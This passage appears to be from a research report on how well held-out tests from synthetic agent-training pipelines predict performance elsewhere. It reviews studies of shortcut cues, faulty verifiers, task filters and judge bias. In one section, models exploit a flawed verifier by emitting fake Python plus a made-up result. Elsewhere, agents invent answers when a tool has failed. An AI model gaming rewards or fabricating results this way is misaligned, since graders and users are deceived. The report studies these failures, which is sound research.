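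Suppose that the agent can repair any bug it finds. Reading the code finds the bug in 50% of tasks, whatever their origin. The newest file contains the bug in 90% of this pipeline's tasks, but in only 10% of tasks from other origins, where it is no more likely to be faulty than any other file. If the agent goes by the timestamp in a share $q$ of tasks and reads the code in the rest, its scores are:

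$$S_{\text{same}} = 0.5(1-q) + 0.9q = 0.5 + 0.4q$$

$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.5(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.5 - 0.4q$$

The origin gap is $0.8q$. During training, using the timestamp earns a reward more often than reading does, so $q$ will tend to rise. As it rises, the score on held-out tasks from the pipeline goes up and the score on tasks from other sources goes down.

| What the agent does | Same-origin score | Different-origin score | Origin gap (points) |
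|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads the code | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Opens the newest file in half the tasks, reads in the others | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Always opens the newest file | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Opens the newest file, then reads the code if the bug isn't there | 95% | 55% | 40 |

The instance gap is zero in every row, since fresh tasks from the pipeline have the same telltale timestamps. The agent in the last row has the same origin gap as the one that opens the newest file in half the tasks, but it is far more useful. It does slightly better on other people's tasks than an agent that only reads, because checking the newest file first does no harm. If it started out as a pure reader, a same-origin test would show a gain of 45 points from training, of which 5 would carry over to other origins. A large origin gap therefore means that the held-out score predicts performance elsewhere poorly,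 but it doesn't mean that training made the agent worse.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether real agents depend on such a cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a small set of tools for map queries and calculations until it succeeded almost every time. They then kept a tool's familiar name but rewrote its description to forbid using it. This change lowered the original model's accuracy by 29.8 points. After 800 steps of supervised training on worked examples, the drop was 50.4 points, so training had made the model more dependent on the name. Agents trained by reinforcement learning lost less accuracy. The test was adversarial, and ordinary tools from another origin would probably cause a smaller drop.

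### Situations the origin never produces

Agents can't learn to handle events that never occur in training, and a held-out set from the same origin won't contain those events either. Tool failures are one example. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) reports that 24,510 of 177,700 tool returns in nine public agent benchmarks, or about 14%, were errors. Its pipeline keeps only tools that compile and pass all their tests, then deliberately adds failures. A pipeline that skipped the second step would produce tools that nearly always work. If 14% of calls failed independently in another environment, an agent that makes ten calls per task would meet at least one failure in 78% of its tasks.

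In Lv and colleagues' sandbox, a tool sometimes returned nothing and gave no warning. This hurt the performance of both the supervised agents and those trained by reinforcement learning, and longer training made them less able to adapt. In another test, the tool returned a message telling the agent to use a different tool. The agents trained by reinforcement learning switched immediately, but the supervised ones often carried on as if the call had worked. This change lowered the original model's score by 8.5 points and the score of the model with 800 steps of supervised training by 45.3. The supervised model had learned only from examples of successful calls, so it had never needed to check a tool's reply for signs of failure.

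### Errors that both verifiers make

When one pipeline writes the tests for both sets, the tests may accept the same wrong behaviour in both. The damage depends on the kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it is unrelated to the answer's content, and systematic if it depends on something like the format or a keyword. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so the agent still learns to give right answers, but more slowly. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, the agent can learn to use that word.

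Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this kind in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 of training, almost every answer earned a reward, and real accuracy stopped improving well below the level that training with a correct verifier would have reached. Another version accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result, and their real accuracy fell to almost zero.

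The models saw each sum only once, so the training rewards were already scores on unseen problems. The model that had learned to give approximate answers would have scored near-perfectly on a held-out set with the same verifier.

Those errors were artificial, and natural ones can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP. The reward came from either the original tests, about three per task, or a set of about 105 extra tests per task. Weak tests accept the same wrong program every time it appears, and the model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward. The two versions scored only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks graded with the extra tests.

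The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and training didn't make them noticeably more common. So the weak tests inflated the measured score without any detectable loss of skill, at least for a model of this size trained for 400 steps. A held-out set graded by the weak tests would presumably have shown much of the same inflation.

### A filter that keeps only solvable tasks

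Pipelines usually discard tasks that no one can solve, since the agent would learn nothing from them. The same filter also shapes the test set. The *Endless Terminals* pipeline kept a task if o3 solved it at least once in 16 attempts. A task that o3 has a 20% chance of solving on each attempt has a 97% chance of being kept, while a task with a 1% chance per attempt has only a 15% chance. The held-out tasks, like the training tasks, are therefore mostly within o3's ability.

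A lack of hard tasks raises the held-out score relative to the score on ordinary work, but it isn't part of the origin gap, which compares scores on sets of matched difficulty. A lack of impossible tasks can change how the agent behaves. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 maths problems that all had answers. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, but that reply never earned a reward. After training, the models gave that reply to at most 16% of unanswerable questions across three test sets, and in most cases to almost none.

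The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. After this change, three of the four models declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, including factual ones unrelated to maths. The smallest model barely improved on the maths questions. Held-out problems from the original collection could not have revealed the models' habit of answering unanswerable questions, because they all had answers.

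Lv and colleagues found the same thing with tools. They made a necessary tool fail permanently, with no alternative, so the right response was to say that the task was impossible. The original model did so 12.2% of the time, and after 800 steps of supervised training it did so 0.2% of the time. When the training data included examples of unrecoverable failures, along with other disturbances, the rate was 99.6%. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often noticed the failure but made up an answer anyway.

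### When the gap is zero or negative

A shared origin need not produce any of these effects. The agent in the toy example that always reads the code scores 50% everywhere, so a same-origin test of it is perfectly accurate. The gap is also small if the new origin is similar to the training origins. A theorem in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) limits the error on a new source to a weighted average of the errors on the training sources, plus a term that grows with the distance between the new source and that mixture of training sources. So if a new pipeline's tasks look like a blend of tasks from the training pipelines, the agent can't do much worse on them than on the training tasks.

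The theorem only sets an upper limit, and an agent may do well on tasks unlike those it trained on. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, carried over well even to realistic settings such as the science tasks of SciWorld. Training on the realistic household tasks of ALFWorld carried over worst, although the study covered too few environments to establish a general rule. Agents can also learn things from a single pipeline that are useful outside it. The *SynthTools* (2025) pipeline produced 6,800 tool environments and kept only solvable, verifiable tasks. Models trained on these tasks improved on several outside benchmarks, including some with real online services.

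The gap can be negative. If the toy agent goes by the timestamp in half its tasks and moves to a company where the newest file is always the faulty one, its score rises from 70% to 75%, for an origin gap of −5 points. Faulty tests can have the same effect. If many of a pipeline's tasks were like the archiving script, whose tests required spellings that the instruction didn't give, the held-out score would be too low, and the same agent could do better on equally hard tasks from other authors who state their requirements in full.

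## What happens when held-out tasks share templates or a hand-built suite?

Researchers who know that new seeds make a weak test often hold out more, for example a whole template, environment or type of task. The same people usually wrote both the training and test tasks, but the two sets can still look very different. How far the score falls depends heavily on how similar the test tasks are to the nearest training task.

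### Holding out whole templates

The clearest demonstration predates today's language models. *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Linjordet and Balog, 2020) studies neural networks that translate English questions into queries for DBpedia, a large database of facts. The data came from DBNQA, a collection of 894,499 question-query pairs that other researchers had generated from templates. One template asks whether a company belongs to an industry, and filling its slots gives questions such as "Is tiger aircraft in the aerospace industry?"

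Earlier work had randomly assigned 80% of the pairs in this collection to training. The collection averages more than 160 pairs per template, so nearly every test question shared a template with questions in the training set. Linjordet and Balog instead assigned whole templates to either training or testing. They trained three small networks, two of which had attention, a mechanism for looking back at individual words of the question. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the wording of a predicted query matches the correct one.

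| Network | Random split, test questions | Template split, new questions from training templates | Template split, questions from held-out templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 62.5 | 65.0 | 41.1 |
| Global attention | 79.2 | 85.1 | 54.4 |
| Local attention | 80.5 | 84.7 | 54.6 |

The scores in the last two columns come from the same trained networks but differ by 24 to 31 points. Scores on the random split were close to those on familiar templates, so they gave almost no information about performance on unfamiliar ones. Still, the networks did learn something more general. When Linjordet and Balog increased the training data from an eighth of the set to all of it, the two networks with attention improved on held-out templates too.

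A BLEU score of 54 doesn't mean that about half the queries would return the right answer, because database queries share a lot of standard wording. DBNQA also doesn't record which template produced each question, so Linjordet and Balog had to infer this with matching rules. Most of DBNQA's templates come from an older set of 5,000 questions, whose makers built them from only 38 query patterns. A held-out template therefore probably had the same underlying pattern as many training templates, and even the lower scores are for questions with the same origin as the training data.

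Later work found that tests on held-out templates can be very easy or very hard. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, trained four pretrained models to turn questions into small programs, and tested them on program structures absent from training. Average accuracy was 85% to 88% on one synthetic dataset but only 24% to 28% on another, in which people had rephrased the questions. The four models mostly failed on the same questions. A question was hard if its program contained a small piece of structure, such as one operation nested inside another, that never occurred in training and had no close counterpart there. A rule based on this predicted the models' successes and failures fairly well on all the datasets.

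### 400 environments from one team

Current suites for training language models often hold out whole kinds of problem. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built RLVE-Gym, a collection of 400 handmade environments. These are much simpler than the agent environments described earlier, because the model answers each problem in a single written turn, without tools.

Each environment has an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In the sorting environment, the template is an instruction to put a list of numbers in ascending order. The generator makes a random list, which is about 10% longer at each difficulty level, and the verifier compares the model's answer with the output of a sorting program. When the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the difficulty goes up by one level. In other environments, the model has to find integrals, solve Sudoku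 puzzles or find paths through a network, and many environments are adapted from programming competition problems.

For their main test of generalisation, Zeng and colleagues picked 50 of the 400 environments at random and generated 50 problems from each. They call the resulting 2,500 problems out-of-distribution. They then chose 256 of the other 350 environments for training and trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller ones. The first collection is multiplication alone, and the second adds division, sorting and a number game. For all four models, training on more environments gave higher accuracy on the held-out ones. (The results appear only as curves, without exact scores.)

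A single generator can already produce endless problems, so this improvement comes from the variety of the environments rather than the amount of data. Training on more kinds of problem helped models on new kinds of problem, which is a much stronger result than in Procgen, where training on more levels of a game helped agents on new levels of the same game. A model that had only learned a procedure for long multiplication would get little help from it in most of the 50 test environments.

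However, a random split tends to put closely related tasks in both the training and test sets. CountdownClose is in the test set and CountdownEqual is in the training set, and their names suggest two versions of the same number puzzle. The same is true of SkyscraperPuzzle and SkyscraperSumPuzzle, sorting with two stacks and with one, and SubgraphIsomorphism and GraphIsomorphism.

If a held-out environment has one close relative among the other 399, that relative has a 256/399, or 64%, chance of being in the training set. If it has two, the chance that at least one is in training is 87%. With only 16 training environments chosen at random, the chance for a single relative would be 4%. Going from 16 environments to 256 therefore adds near relatives of the test problems as well as general variety, and average accuracy on the test set doesn't show how much each contributes. Training on a relative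 is legitimate, but carrying over a method from one Countdown puzzle to another is weaker evidence of generalization than solving a puzzle unlike any in training.

With the intraclass correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the 2,500 test problems would also carry only about as much information as 231 independent ones.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training on the suite helps outside it. In a separate run, they used all 400 environments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had already trained by reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logical reasoning rose by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training added only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much compute. Other people wrote the benchmarks, so the 3.37-point gain is good evidence that part of what a model learns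 from the suite is useful elsewhere.

Subtracting the 3.37 points from the gain on held-out environments would not reliably measure an origin gap, because the two results come from different runs. The model that gained 3.37 points had trained on all 400 environments, including the 50 test ones, so it has no held-out score within the suite. The models with held-out scores trained on at most 256 environments. The benchmarks also differ from the held-out problems in difficulty and use various scoring methods. The programming benchmark, for example, counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

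The gain on outside benchmarks also depends on how developers use a suite. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model on separate environments raised its average on outside benchmarks only from 48.2 to 48.8. The researchers then combined environments from the same pool into longer problems, which required the model to chain several operations and track intermediate results. With the same amount of training data, the average reached 51.3. Since both versions drew on the same pool, a small gain on outside benchmarks doesn't prove that a suite has little training value.

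### Transfer inside and outside Reasoning Gym

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a similar suite of more than 100 generators, grouped into domains such as algebra, algorithms, logic and games. They tested transfer at three distances from the training tasks. First, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks from one domain and tested it on a held-out task from the same domain. Second, they trained it on one domain and tested it on others. Third, they trained both this model and Llama-3.2-3B on the suite's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks and tested them on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

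| Test tasks | Number of comparisons | Average change (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out task, same domain | 5 | +6.1 | +2.0 to +11.7 |
| Other domains of the suite | 16 | +9.7 | −2.3 to +29.1 |
| GSM8K and MATH | 4 | +3.0 | +0.5 to +9.7 |

The largest gain within a domain was in algebra, where accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7%. The smallest gains were in cognition (+2.0 percentage points) and games (+3.3). Each held-out task had 50 problems, so one problem was worth 2 points and these two gains could easily be due to chance. Across domains, training on algorithms raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%.

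Gains were larger on average across domains than within them, which is odd, though the two comparisons use different test tasks and that may explain it. The model trained on games is especially puzzling because its algebra score rose by 21.8 points even though its reward stopped rising early in training. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach a general skill of satisfying constraints that also helps with algebra.

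Part of the gain in every domain may simply come from learning the answer format, which the whole suite shares. The training reward was 1.0 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for putting it in the right format, and rewards jumped at the start of training as the models learned the format. The test scores count only correct answers, but a correct answer gets no credit if the verifier can't find it in the output. A control model trained on the format reward alone would show how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

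The outside benchmarks partly fit this explanation. The GSM8K prompt included eight worked examples, which would show any model how to set out its answer, and both models gained only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. The MATH prompt had no examples, and Qwen gained 9.7 points. However, MATH is also harder, which left more room for improvement. Llama gained just 1.1 points on MATH after training on the same tasks, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

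The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports that reasoning transfers much less well when training and test environments use different prompt templates. Reasoning Gym varies names and wording to help prevent this dependence on templates. In one logic puzzle, for example, the truth-tellers and liars may be knights and knaves or sages and fools, but the same people chose the puzzle either way.

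Researchers can at least report scores separately by how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains on 13 kinds of Reasoning Gym problem and reports separate scores for those 13, for other problem types from the suite, and for outside benchmarks, which are the only group it labels "out-of-domain".

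### New task types in one simulated house

The household game ALFWorld is closer to the agent environments in this report because the agent acts over many turns. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes the game's standard generalisation test, which uses 134 tasks of the six types seen in training, set in new rooms. The stricter test mentioned earlier holds out two of the six types.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) lists results for both tests. In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a method called RLVMR succeeded in 89.1% of tasks in familiar rooms and 87.9% in new rooms. When it trained on only four task types, it succeeded in 56.3% of tasks of the other two types. New rooms therefore hardly matter in ALFWorld, and a good score in them shows little about new kinds of task. In ScienceWorld, which has text-based science tasks,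 the corresponding figures were 46.9%, 34.4% and 26.5%, so most of the drop occurred while the task types were still familiar.

The drop to 56.3% might have nothing to do with training, since the two held-out types could simply be harder. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* also reports scores for the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, which makes it possible to check this. The table compares that model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained by meta-reinforcement learning. The meta-reinforcement learning agent has up to three attempts at a task, writes notes after a failure, and is trained to make early attempts useful for later ones.

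| Task type | In training? | Untrained (%) | Ordinary RL (%) | Meta-RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Yes | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine in light | Yes | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean and place | Yes | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat and place | Yes | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and place | No | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Pick two and place | No | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the average success rate was 83.3% on the four trained task types and 47.1% on the two held-out ones, a difference of 36 points. But the difference was already 27.5 points before training, so most of it comes from the held-out tasks being harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning widened it by about 9 points. Meta-reinforcement learning widened it by only about 1 point, partly because the agent was close to 100% on most of the trained types and couldn't improve much further.

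Heating and cooling are a better comparison because the two tasks have the same steps with a different appliance, and the untrained model did about equally well on both. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 41.8 points to heating, which was in training, and only 15.3 to cooling, which was not. This suggests that much of the benefit was specific to the trained task. But cleaning was also in training and gained just 19.5 points, so one pair of tasks isn't enough to be sure. With meta-reinforcement learning, heating gained 44.7 points and cooling 38.2, so most of the benefit carried over to cooling. ALFWorld's standard test sets have fewer than 25 tasks per type on average, and individual figures like these are uncertain.

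All of this happens inside one simulator, where every command follows a fixed grammar with verbs such as "take", "heat" and "cool", as described in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026). The prompt in the meta-reinforcement-learning study also lists the commands available at each moment. An agent that never had to cool anything in training has still learned to search the house, carry objects and use appliances, and can pick the cooling command from a list.

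The held-out types can also become familiar to researchers. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses the same two ALFWorld types, cooling objects and moving pairs of them, as its test set. If researchers keep choosing methods that do well on these types, the tasks gradually stop being a fresh test, even though no agent trains on them. The same study also splits MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon tasks, with "wear" among the training tasks and "put on" among the test tasks.

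### How much does a new environment in the same suite prove?

Training on some tasks in a suite doesn't guarantee a good score on the others. *MindTopo* (2026) trained models on four spatial reasoning tasks at a time and tested them on others. On a 3D maze, they scored between 18.6% and 20.3%, compared with 18.4% before training. On another task, the score fell from 19.6% to 6.5% or less. In *Gym-V* (2026), a suite of visual environments, training on geometry made models worse at some other categories, and training on a single multi-turn game helped mostly with that game. A model that improves across 50 unfamiliar environments, as in RLVE-Gym, has therefore passed a test it could easily have failed, unlike a test that only changes the seeds.

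But choosing those environments at random can't remove what all 400 have in common. Zeng and colleagues print the full templates of six environments. Four have a section headed "Output Format", and in all six the verifier gives the lowest possible reward, −1, to an answer it can't read. A model can learn to follow such instructions carefully in any training environment and benefit in every test environment. This skill is useful, but the test is supposed to measure reasoning ability.

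The training and held-out environments also share the same choice of problems. The team wanted problems with unambiguous instructions and answers that a program could check, and it left tasks such as creative writing and open-ended research for future work. The 50 held-out environments are a fair sample of what the team might build next under the same rules. They don't test how a model would handle a vague request, or a task where it must also decide what counts as a good answer.

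## What does a language-model pipeline leave in every environment it writes?

The 400 handmade environments shared one team's choices about what makes a good problem. In a synthesis pipeline, people make some of these choices once, when they write the prompts, and a language model makes the rest each time the pipeline runs.

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a pipeline called Agent World Model and print its prompts, so readers can trace where many of the environments' shared features come from. They used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments with ten tasks each, for about $57 per hundred environments. Each is a small imitation of an online service, with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a way to check whether the agent did what the user wanted.

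### From a list of websites to a working environment

The pipeline starts with the names of 100 popular websites and uses GPT-5 to invent more services. The prompt specifies services whose data can be faked, such as orders and bookings, and rules out news sites, encyclopedias, search engines and chatbots. Another model call rejects services that don't mainly involve creating, reading, updating and deleting records. A filter then removes near-duplicates, and a cap on each category keeps online shops from crowding out other services.

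The scenarios cover many industries but only one kind of software. In a random sample of 100, at least six are about pets, probably because the prompt lists "Pet Services" as a category to cover. Twelve have "Hub" in their names, such as GuildForge Esports Hub and KitchenGrid Restaurant Ops Hub. The prompt doesn't mention hubs, so this pattern presumably comes from GPT-5.

GPT-5 then writes the tasks. One task for a music service is to create a playlist with a given name and description and add the ten most popular tracks by Daft Punk. The prompt requires each task to be a single sentence containing all the necessary information, and it excludes tasks that involve logging in or need a screen. The agent therefore gets no practice asking users what they mean or refusing users who lack permission.

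Then GPT-5 designs a database with only the tables that the ten tasks need, and fills it with records. The prompt requires everything a task mentions to exist and searches to return results. The current user always has the ID number 1 and owns most of the data. The median database has 18 tables and only 121 records, so an agent could learn to read a whole table to find what it needs. This would work throughout the suite but fail on a real service with millions of records.

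GPT-5 writes a specification for the tools and then a Python program of about 2,000 lines, with 35 tools on average. The prompt specifies that each tool should do one small thing, and it forbids error handling and any input checks beyond type. A real service usually explains what was wrong with a request, but these tools are more likely to crash. Wang and colleagues attributed 44% of the bugs they inspected in their environments to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. The ban on input checks probably contributed, and it applied to all 1,000 environments.

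Finally, GPT-5 writes a description of what success and failure would look like for each task, and a verification program that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. During training, GPT-5 also judges each attempt using the program's output and the record of the agent's actions. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

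The pipeline runs the database commands and the tool code, and gives GPT-5 up to five attempts to fix any errors. This tests whether the code runs, but not whether an agent can finish the tasks. Two other models reviewed 100 of the environments. They found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked. Held-out tasks from this pipeline would therefore include some impossible ones, unlike the tasks that o3 filtered in *Endless Terminals*.

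Wang and colleagues found very little repetition across environments. No function in one environment had a close structural copy in another, and the overlap in tool names was 0.4%. But a comparison of whole names counts "get_playlists" and "get_products" as completely different, although an agent that knows one could easily guess the other. These checks therefore rule out copying but provide little evidence about shared conventions.

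They also ran the pipeline with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3.5 as the writing model. The average distance between environments was 0.34 with GPT-5, 0.31 with Claude and 0.35 with Qwen, and they concluded that the diversity comes from the pipeline's design rather than the model. That is plausible, and it suggests the prompts determine a lot. However, the figures only show that each model's environments were about equally spread out, not whether the three models wrote similar environments.

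### How the trained agents did elsewhere

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 526 of the environments and tested them on three outside benchmarks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly. In τ²-bench, the agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. MCP-Universe uses real online services, such as those for maps and financial data.

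| Model size | BFCLv3, before → after | τ²-bench, before → after | MCP-Universe, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.92 → 64.50 | 15.83 → 22.57 | 6.15 → 6.70 |
| 8 billion | 53.83 → 65.94 | 26.44 → 33.45 | 6.70 → 11.17 |
| 14 billion | 61.25 → 70.18 | 36.69 → 39.03 | 8.38 → 12.29 |

All nine scores went up, though some of the gains are tiny. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply that it has 179 tasks, so the smallest model went from solving 11 to 12, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 12 to 20. But the gains on BFCLv3 are large, and other people wrote these benchmarks, so training in a single pipeline's environments clearly taught the agents something useful outside it.

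Training the smallest model on 10 of the pipeline's environments made it much worse on the outside benchmarks, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further.

Part of the improvement may come from practice with the interface. In training, an agent had to call "list_tools" exactly once, at the start, and use "call_tool" to reach every other tool. Any format mistake ended the attempt with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues adapted the outside benchmarks to the same two commands, so the trained agents had practice with the interface that the original models lacked.

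A second group of agents makes it unlikely that this explains everything. They trained on the same tasks and tools, but GPT-5 made up the tools' replies instead of a program generating them. These agents presumably practised the same interface, yet the 8-billion-parameter one scored 52.53 on BFCLv3, slightly below the original model. The 14-billion-parameter one, however, scored 67.68, most of the way to 70.18.

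The results also reflect the pipeline's lack of tasks that an agent should refuse. In the part of BFCLv3 that tests for made-up tool calls, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 76.42 to 70.80, while the other two sizes barely changed. Wang and colleagues blame their format reward, which always encourages the agent to use tools. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 tasks that need the fewest tool calls and only 1.1 on those that need the most.

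An outside benchmark may also resemble the training set more than it appears to. Another pipeline, EnvScaler, builds its environments from existing collections of tasks. Training on them raised the 8-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score to 39.39, well above Agent World Model's result, but lowered its BFCLv3 score to 36.83. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, but don't test this.

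Wang and colleagues do not report how the trained agents scored on the 474 environments they left out of training, so none of these figures is an origin gap.

### Can a classifier tell which model wrote a text?

Some of what a pipeline leaves behind comes from the writing model rather than the prompts. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how recognisable this is in ordinary text. They collected 11,000 replies to the same prompts from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model to identify which model wrote each one. On the remaining 1,000 per model, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

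The marks are hard to remove. In a similar test with four smaller models, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3%. It fell to 93.0% when the prompt limited replies to one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when the prompt asked for plain text without formatting. Shuffling the words in each reply barely changed accuracy, so much of the signal comes from which words a model uses. But accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the replies, which suggests that their content helps identify the model too.

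The marks also persist when the prompts change. A classifier trained on replies to one set of largely synthetic conversations identified the right model for 92.4% of replies to questions from real users. A team that rewrote all its prompts but kept using GPT-5 would therefore probably leave some of the same marks in its new environments. Switching to a closely related model changes the marks less than switching to another company's model. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

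Sun and colleagues studied conversational replies from models that are now about two years old. Database tables and tool code leave less room for style, especially when a prompt dictates their structure, so we can't infer from these accuracies how recognisable the writer of an environment would be. But given these results, task descriptions, names and sample data probably contain similar marks.

### Would a different writing model make the test independent?

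Two models can word their answers differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart and still use the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that this is widespread when models answer open-ended questions. In its best-known example, 25 models each responded 50 times to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". The responses reportedly formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

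Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and disagree with part of it. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The responses therefore had one extremely popular idea rather than two main groups. There is about a 65% chance that two of the 750 new responses drawn at random both mention a river.

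Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection is to how the original study measured similarity. The study turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Responses to different prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some remains unexplained.

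This matters for held-out environments because a new pipeline with a different writing model might make many of the same choices. If two models each planted a bug in a program that handles dates, both might make it count months from zero. An agent that had learned to look for that bug would then do well in both the training and held-out environments, and its held-out score would seem to confirm that it is good at debugging in general. The metaphor experiments don't show how often this happens in environments, which involve many more decisions than a one-line metaphor.

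Human authors might also choose the obvious bug, just as people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and then expecting it would help the agent with human-written tasks too. The problem is choices that models share with one another but not with people. *Hivemind* has no human responses for comparison. *Machine individuality* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from models' ratings of words on 14 scales. What the models agreed on explained 32.1% of the variation in the ratings, more than any other source, though each model also had consistent quirks. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.48 to 0.67), so some of what they agree on may be peculiar to models.

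Varying the prompts helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or less typical metaphors, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, averaged over 12 topics, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### When the judge is related to the writer

A model's preferences can also affect grading. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied how a language model judges a "student" model trained on text from the same model or a related one. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students by comparing their answers.

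To measure the bias, Li and colleagues compared the win rate a student received from its own teacher with its average win rate from the two teachers in the comparison. Suppose two students are equally good, and each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, and 60% is one fifth higher, so the preference leakage score is 20%.

They tested three relationships between the model that wrote the training data and the judge: the two were the same model, one had learned from the other's output, or both belonged to the same family. The table gives average scores over two benchmarks for students based on Mistral 7B, with data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

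| Relationship between data writer and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, then answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

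The bias was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model, but it was small between distant members of a model family. It also depended on the models involved. In comparisons between students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% for one student model and 1.7% for the other, even though each judge was also one of the teachers.

When asked directly to recognise their students, the judges did about as well as chance, whereas a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, so about half the bias in that case seems to come from style.

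In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes the environments and grades the attempts, but the agents learn differently from the students that Li and colleagues studied. Those students copied their teacher's answers, and the effect was much weaker (5.2%) when they learned from the teacher's preferences between two answers. An agent in Agent World Model reads task descriptions and tool output that GPT-5 wrote but never imitates GPT-5's answers, which is a less direct way to pick up its style. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so an agent could learn to write the kind of closing summary that GPT-5 favors when grading. A held-out set with the same judge would also reward those summaries.

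The database comparison limits this, because a persuasive summary doesn't add a missing playlist to the database. Wang and colleagues also compared ways of grading. The 8-billion-parameter agent scored 55.46 on BFCLv3 when trained with the judge alone, 60.00 with the verification program alone, and 65.94 with both. Since BFCLv3 has its own scoring, this suggests that a judge with access to the program's results mostly rewards real success.

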